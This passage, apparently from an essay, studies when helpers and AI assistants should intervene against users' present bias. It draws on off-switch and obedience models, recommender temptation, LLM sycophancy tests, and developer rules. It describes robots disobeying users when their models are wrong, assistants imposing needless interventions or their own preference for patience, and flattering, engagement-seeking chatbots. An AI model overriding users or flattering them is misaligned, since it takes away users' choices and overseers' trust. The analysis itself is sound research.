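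For a user with a k of 1, the usual δ is about 0.37 and the proposed one is 0.5. Suppose a distraction is available immediately and a goal worth 1 unit arrives one period later. The user gives in if the distraction is worth more than 0.5. An assistant that uses the proposed δ predicts this threshold correctly, but one that uses 0.37 also predicts that the user will give in to a distraction worth 0.4, so it intervenes unnecessarily.

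If the distraction is ten periods away and the goal eleven, the user prefers the distraction only if it is worth more than about 0.92. Both assistants expect a lapse at much lower values, so they intervene too often. But neither overestimates the user's patience, so neither misses a lapse. Moore and colleagues prove that this holds generally for tasks that end at a goal or a distraction, and that 1/(1 + k) causes fewer needless interventions than e^(−k). The proof assumes that actions have certain outcomes, that the work along the way isn't unpleasant, and that the assistant plans as if an intervention made the user perfectly patient.

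Simulations of 1,000 small random tasks then relaxed these assumptions. The assistant had to learn what each of the user's actions led to. The proposed δ did better than a hyperbolic model that had been given the user's true k. The hyperbolic model predicted more accurately how much users valued their options, but its few mistakes more often led it to leave users alone when they needed help. When the hyperbolic model knew the task perfectly, it did as well as the best possible policy.

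For a real user, the guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of k. Moore and colleagues suggest measuring k with a questionnaire about money, but people show much more present bias over effort than over money. If the questionnaire gives a k of 1 and the user's k for writing is 2, the assistant will miss immediate distractions worth between 0.33 and 0.5. In the simulations, an assistant whose δ was 0.2 higher than proposed missed more of the interventions that users needed. The researchers also left out preference reversals, which are the reason for suspecting present bias.

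The simulations also assumed that the goal was the user's own. An unnecessary intervention therefore affected only someone who would have reached the goal anyway, never someone with a good reason to stop. If the score counts only whether users reach the goal, making the ill user write in week 1 would be a success. The simulations also began in situations where the best policy was to intervene. This is suitable for comparing methods, but we can learn little from it about an assistant that spends most of its time with people who need no help.

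The third assumption was that missed interventions are worse than needless ones. The assistant's score rose by 1 when the user reached the goal, fell by 1 when they ended up at a distraction, and fell by 0.1 for each intervention. A single intervention that turns a distraction into the goal is therefore worth 2 points, so the assistant should intervene if there is at least a 5 percent chance that the user needs it. The simulated users valued the goal at 1 and the distraction at up to 0.5, so for them reaching the goal could be worth only 0.5 more. If we ignore effort, an assistant that used those values would need at least a 20 percent chance to justify intervening. The paper's appendix gives the penalty for an intervention as 0.2, which would double both percentages.

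The assumption is reasonable for heart medicine, where missing a dose may be dangerous and an unnecessary reminder is a brief nuisance. But when a user is resting after a hard week, interrupting their film may be worse than not intervening.

### Asking before acting

A helper who is unsure can describe what they intend to do and wait for an answer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study this option in *The Off-Switch Game*, using a robot designed to do what is best for a person but uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, propose the action and let the person stop it, or switch itself off. If the person allows exactly those actions that benefit them, proposing is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever, given the robot's information, the action could either help or harm them.

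Suppose the helper asks in week 1 for permission to make the user write. If the naive user would agree and the ill one would refuse, asking would gain 10p on average. This exceeds the average gain from the better of forcing and doing nothing by the smaller of 10p and 5(1 − p). The difference is largest when p is 1/3, where forcing and doing nothing are equally good on average. When p is 0.95, asking adds only a quarter of a unit and may not be worth the trouble.

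But everything depends on how the user answers. The table assumes that p is one half, so forcing without asking would gain 2.5 units.

| How the users answer | Expected gain from asking |
|---|---|
| According to their long-run interest | 5 |
| At random | 1.25 |
| Both refuse | 0 |

The last row is the realistic one. In week 1 the naive user still plans to write next week, so they turn the offer down just as the ill user does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deferring to a person is worthwhile only if that person is more likely to allow an action the more it benefits them. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

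The helper can ask a better question if it makes an agreement with the user in advance. Before the first Saturday, writing in week 1 seems less burdensome to the naive user than writing in week 2, so they won't object if the helper offers, free of charge, to insist on week 1 unless they are ill. That Saturday, the helper only has to ask whether they are ill.

Some users will say yes so that they can go to the cinema. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find that a person has no incentive to lie to a robot that is trying to serve their preferences. In their model, people's interests stay the same and their errors are random, mostly between options they value almost equally. But a present-biased user errs in the same direction every time, and on Saturday has a motive to exaggerate a headache.

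Benavoli and colleagues also show that comparisons can reveal only the order of someone's preferences. In their example, a robot learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto from their choices between two amounts. However many choices they make, the robot can't learn how much better they find one risotto than another. The helper's rule depends on the sizes of gains and losses, so asking "would you rather write now or next week?" isn't enough. Asking what the user would give up to avoid writing today would be more useful.

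### When a refusal should count

A refusal is evidence against intervening only if users the intervention would hurt refuse more often than users it would help. Suppose p starts at one half and the ill user always refuses. If naive users refuse nine times in ten, a refusal lowers p only to 0.47, and force still passes the test. If they refuse four times in ten, it lowers p to 0.29, and force fails. A helper who knows how this user has answered before, and what happened afterwards, can estimate these rates.

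This concerns only what the helper can learn from a refusal. If the helper's authority comes from the user's instructions, a refusal may also end that authority, whatever the value of p.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot that infers what a person wants from imperfect orders, and acts on its best estimate, can do better than one that obeys every order. The more erratic the person, the more the robot eventually gains, although it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative. The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person, so it does not show that even a clever assistant should overrule users whenever its estimate favours doing so.

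When the robot's model left out something the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and the person could be better off with a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant considerations, the robot obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too much rather than too little, and erring towards obedience for now. A helper that doesn't consider illness will take every refusal in week 1 for procrastination. Adding illness to its list of possible reasons corrects this, even if most users turn out to be well.

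They also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person is missing something. With one common method of estimation, the robot should nearly always follow the person's first order, so if it would disobey that order, its model is probably wrong. A similar check works in the report example. If the helper warns the user on the second Saturday, a naive user who believes the warning will write, and so will one who has recovered from an illness. A user who says they believe the warning and still goes to the cinema fits neither description. They may still be ill, or have heard that the client no longer wants the report, and the helper should find out why they went before doing anything more.

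## Checking the helper's own errors and interests

Helpers who weigh the gain from intervening against the loss make most of the estimates themselves, and they often have a stake in the decision. For example, the runner's friend wants company, and Schelling admitted to a similar bias.

### People who choose for others

Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels (2021) studied this kind of helper in *What Motivates Paternalism?* Some participants decided which payments, on different dates, another person could choose from, so they could leave an impatient choice available or remove it. They often removed it even when they could have given advice instead, and they believed that removing it benefited the other person.

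Concern about present bias can't fully explain what they did, because they also removed impatient options when every payment was in the future. Someone who prefers the earlier payment in that case is showing ordinary impatience, which is acceptable even by the long-run standard.

The researchers compared two explanations. Participants might have removed the options that they wished they could resist themselves, as a dieter might hide the biscuits from guests, or they might have pushed other people towards the choices they themselves aspired to make. The results fitted the second explanation. Participants' decisions in the laboratory also predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies. Bernheim and Taubinsky had suspected economists of imposing the values of successful workaholics on everyone else, and this study, which Bernheim co-wrote, suggests that other people impose their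 values too. A friend who feels sure that the Friday user should be writing may be applying their own aspirations for how to spend Fridays.

People are more restrained when the other person has got the facts wrong. In *Free to Fail?*, Björn Bartling, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2023) asked Americans whether to step in when someone misunderstood their options and was about to choose something they wouldn't want. A large majority gave the person information when they could, but only a minority were willing to take the choice away. It made little difference whether the misunderstanding was the person's own fault. The researchers estimate that about half the participants cared mainly about the person getting what they preferred, while about a third would help only in ways that left the person free to choose.

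The two studies differ too much to compare directly. But a helper can respond to a misunderstanding by explaining, and may have nothing to explain to someone who is impatient. Helpers may therefore be quickest to remove options when the user has made no factual mistake, which is when removing them is least justified.

### When longer use looks like satisfaction

Software that learns from behaviour can misjudge what people want even when it has no ideals to impose on them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping someone would move the bowl.

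In this model, a website shows a user a stream of items, such as short videos. The user has two systems for deciding whether to continue. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to visit the site at all.

Four numbers describe a visit. While system 2 is still interested, an item is worth v on average, and after each item there is a probability q that the interest continues. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something worth W. Finally, p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which the researchers call its "moreishness". On average:

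items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted to watch. The second covers the extra items they watched on impulse, which bring them nothing and waste their time.

Suppose the Friday user takes a break from the report to watch videos. Each video is worth 1.6 units to them while they are interested, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is 0.8, so they want five videos on average.

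| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

If a site makes its videos steadily more moreish, people watch more and more until they suddenly quit. The site could also have reached eight videos by holding the user's interest for longer. With p at 0 and q at 0.875, the user wants all eight and gains 4.8 units. The visit is equally long in both cases, so the site can't tell from its length which kind of change it has made.

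Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the site is run only to make users happy. Even such a site can make the error of treating what people do as proof of what they want, and a site that also earns money from advertising has less reason to correct it. The error can also occur when users aren't acting on impulse. For example, a series of ten tutorials can hold someone's attention longer than one good tutorial but be worth less to them.

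The user in this model is sophisticated and stays away once visits become harmful. A naive user who expects to stop after five videos would visit even when p is 0.8, watch nine, and end up 1 unit worse off. The site would then record its longest visits yet, with no sign that anyone is unhappy.

Longer use of a site is a fair guide to benefit when none of its items are very moreish (likely to leave people wanting more) and all are about equally valuable. To check this, the site's operators can ask people after visits of different lengths how satisfied they were and how long they had meant to stay. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the items are probably both valuable and moreish. But reducing unwanted use to zero would be a poor goal, because people who never visit have no unwanted use, and some items are both more tempting and more worthwhile than others.

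All of this depends on the researchers' explicit choice, at the start, to treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. That choice is close to the long-run standard. Someone who thinks both selves' preferences count would not accept the table's net benefits as a measure of how well the user's afternoon went.

### Recommending what people will actually choose

Even when a site knows which items are good for people, simply recommending those items often fails, as Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD-by-mail service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

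In one model, each option has an enrichment (its real value to the user) and a temptation (its immediate appeal). People choose by a weighted average of the two, for example with a quarter of the weight on enrichment and the rest on temptation.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular science video | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Gambling site | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Serious documentary | 9 | 4 | 5.25 |
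| Writing the report | 10 | 3 | 4.75 |

If the user would otherwise gamble, recommending the documentary achieves nothing, because they will gamble anyway. They would watch the popular science video instead of gambling, and get 6 units rather than 1. If they would otherwise write the report, either video would draw them away from it, so the best recommendation is something dull or nothing. Even a helper who knows everything about the videos can't tell these cases apart without knowing what the user would otherwise do that afternoon.

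Anwar and colleagues prove that, with enough information, the best policy is to recommend whatever item gives the user the most expected enrichment in that round, counting what the user would do after turning it down. In simulations with 1,000 users, this policy did better than recommending items by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. They also tested it on real ratings from the film site MovieLens, but they had to simulate which films people had been offered, and they scored the policy with the same model of behaviour that it relies on. The test therefore can't show that people choose as the model assumes, only that the method can run on real ratings.

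Field evidence supports the idea that what people click on differs from what they prefer on reflection. In a Twitter study by Milli and others, cited by Anwar and colleagues, people were more satisfied with political posts chosen to match their stated preferences than with those chosen for engagement.

### What it takes to retrain the system

Users can influence what a system offers them by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead they have to look for this to be worthwhile. His example is someone who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The music service earns more when people listen longer, and the singer keeps them listening.

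Suppose that calm music is worth 10 units to this user and the singer is worth 8. By refusing the singer, the user gives up 8 units now and gains 2 every time the service plays calm music in future. In the difficult case, where enough other people prefer the singer to keep her as the default, the user refuses only if they look ahead more than

10/(10 − 8) = 5 rounds.

Users with a shorter horizon accept the singer every time, and the service keeps playing her. If she were worth 9, users would need a horizon of more than ten rounds to get rid of her. So the closer the tempting option is to being good enough, the more patient users must be.

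The users in Shirali's model discount exponentially. Present bias would make it harder for them to change the system. If they also gave all future rewards half weight (β = 1/2), the horizon they need would rise from five rounds to nine. Present-biased users, who most need the system to change, would therefore be the least likely to change it.

A small "not this" button can help, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance, because it lets users signal what they want without giving up so much of what the service is playing. If the singer keeps this user listening twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button reduces their benefit by 1 unit, the required horizon falls from 5 rounds to 3.5. Shirali assumes that the service can already predict how different kinds of user behave, so real users may need more patience than in these calculations.

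He mentions that the same incentive could apply to a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot validates everything the client says, conversations may last longer, but the client may make less progress.

### How language models respond to pushback

Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and people may prefer to hear that they deserve an afternoon off. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces a test for this, GoalPref-Bench, with 250 scenarios in which a person's long-term goal conflicts with something they want now. In one, someone who is trying to avoid injury wants extreme workouts.

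In the main test, one copy of the language model Qwen3 235B acted as the adviser and argued for the user's long-term goal, while another copy played the user and pushed back for ten rounds. After each round, another model judged whether the adviser still supported the goal. The odds that the adviser favoured the immediate wish rose by roughly 40 percent a round. Telling the adviser about the user's age, job and personality made no significant difference, but the adviser gave way significantly more often when the simulated user drew on that background to argue from personal experience.

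Giving way is not necessarily weakness, because the adviser had permission to reconsider. In the scenarios, the long-term goal was the genuine one by design, but a real user who spends ten rounds explaining why the goal no longer suits their life may have changed their mind. An adviser that never gave way would get a perfect score but ignore every such user.

Kelley and Riedl also compared single answers from nine models, with and without a description of the user. Another model picked which answer in each pair showed more of a given quality, so 50 percent would mean that the description made no difference. On personal questions from Reddit, the description made the models gentler but also more willing to question the user. Answers written with it were more emotionally validating in 66 percent of pairs and more hedged in 70 percent, but more accepting of how the user had framed the problem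 in only 27 percent. In debates, by contrast, the description made the models more open to the user's opinion.

All these tests used simulated users and a language model as the judge, and the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. But studies with real people give some reason for concern. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite one study in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but their wellbeing didn't improve, and another in which flattering chatbots made people more dependent on them.

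An assistant can also favour patience too much. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on choices between earlier and later rewards. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but only partly adjusted their choices to different people and places. They also favoured the future when choosing for themselves as AI decision makers. If such a preference carried over into their advice, an assistant could push users towards patience simply because it favours patience itself, as participants did in Ambuehl's experiment.

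### What developers' rules ask for

Two large developers publish the rules they want their assistants to follow. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It tells Claude not to encourage more use or reliance than is in the user's interest, but accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The constitution also treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards letting them decide.

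The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* put less weight on the user's long-term good and more on their instructions. If an instruction seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the assistant should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. The document also tells the assistant not to flatter people or adopt earning revenue for OpenAI as its own goal.

Both sets of rules would probably lead to much the same conversation on Friday. If the user asks for a film to watch, the assistant may mention the report once and should then recommend a film. This is close to what soft paternalism allows. The rules give less guidance when the user never mentions a goal, or when Monday's instructions contradict Friday's, since what the user endorses on reflection may also differ between the two days.

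Published rules are evidence of what a company intends, but its assistant may behave differently. Outsiders can test the assistant against those rules, whereas someone who relies on a well-meaning friend has no such rules to check the friend against.

### Training for wellbeing and duties of loyalty

Anderson and colleagues go further and propose that every large provider offer at least one optional mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term wellbeing. They think that training a model on the answers people like best rewards it for saying what is pleasant to hear. For example, someone who keeps asking whether a love interest who isn't replying is just busy will prefer the answer "probably". No single reply is wrong, but after weeks of them the person may still not have faced the situation.

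In the proposed mode, a whole series of conversations would be judged by later results, such as less regret or steady progress towards the user's goals. Providers could collect these results by asking volunteers follow-up questions days or weeks later. Users would also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections briefly in terms of the user's goals, and the user could always overrule it.

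Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would instead borrow from the law on fiduciaries, people such as lawyers and doctors who must act in a client's best interests. The assistant, or in practice the company behind it, would have to disclose conflicts of interest, protect private information and stop seeking attention in ways that harm the user's interests. For instance, if payday lenders had funded the company, the assistant would have to mention this when a user asked about business loans.

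An obvious objection to these proposals is that they let a few companies decide what a good life is for millions of people. Someone has to choose which results count as wellbeing, and a system trained to reduce regret may treat a lazy but happy afternoon differently from a system trained to increase life satisfaction. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, and they take this danger seriously. They distinguish guidance that users have authorised to help them act on their own higher goals from goals that others set for them. They also want many separate bodies to share oversight. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes it more important that someone else holds them to these principles.

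Anderson and colleagues answer the objection with choice, openness and an easy way to opt out, and they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. Their answer works well against the charge of imposing values on unwilling users, but it does less for present-biased users. A naive user sees no more need for a coach than for a commitment device. A user who picks the coach on Monday can switch to the concierge on Friday as soon as the film starts. To constrain that user, the coach mode would need something like the hour's delay in the Friday agreement, which the user would have to ask for in advance.

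Erickson's proposal raises the same difficulty where it requires an assistant to judge the user's best interests. He says an assistant could refuse to help with self-harm but should still answer a question about vaping, and he leaves the line between such cases to be decided in context. The duty of loyalty is easier to defend, because a company can disclose who pays it and refrain from prolonging conversations for profit without deciding what a good life is. Regulators could therefore require loyalty first and leave the rest to the user's choice of mode.

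### Checks the helper can make

Helpers who always intervene can't see when they were wrong to. If a friend blocks the film every Friday and the user writes, the friend never learns whether the user would have written anyway. With the user's agreement, the friend can write down a prediction each Friday of what the user would do without the block, then skip the block on some Fridays chosen at random. If the friend predicted a lapse on four of those Fridays and the user wrote on three of them, the friend has been too pessimistic and should intervene less.

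The helper can check whether present bias is really their concern by imagining the whole choice moved a month into the future. If they would still want to stop the user from choosing the film then, when neither the film nor the writing is immediate, they object to the user's priorities. They can say so as a friend, but they shouldn't describe it as correcting a bias. They can also consider the reverse case. If they would never interrupt a user who keeps giving up planned holidays to work, they are probably imposing their own preference for work.

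The helper should ask who else gains if the user complies, and tell the user the answer. The runner's friend can consider whether they would still knock on the door if they had a cold and couldn't run. A company can check whether its assistant ever recommends a rival product, a human adviser or closing the app when an independent expert would.

Software makers who ask users how the help worked out should also ask people who have stopped using the software. Otherwise the results will leave out the unhappiest users.

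Tests of an assistant should also count both the times it gives way to a user who is giving in to temptation and the times it pressures one who has a good reason to stop. For every scenario involving temptation, testers can write another in nearly the same words in which the user is ill, the client has cancelled or the goal has changed. An assistant that insists on the task in both versions, or gives way in both, isn't distinguishing between them. Someone other than the developer should write the scenarios, because the developer benefits from a good score.
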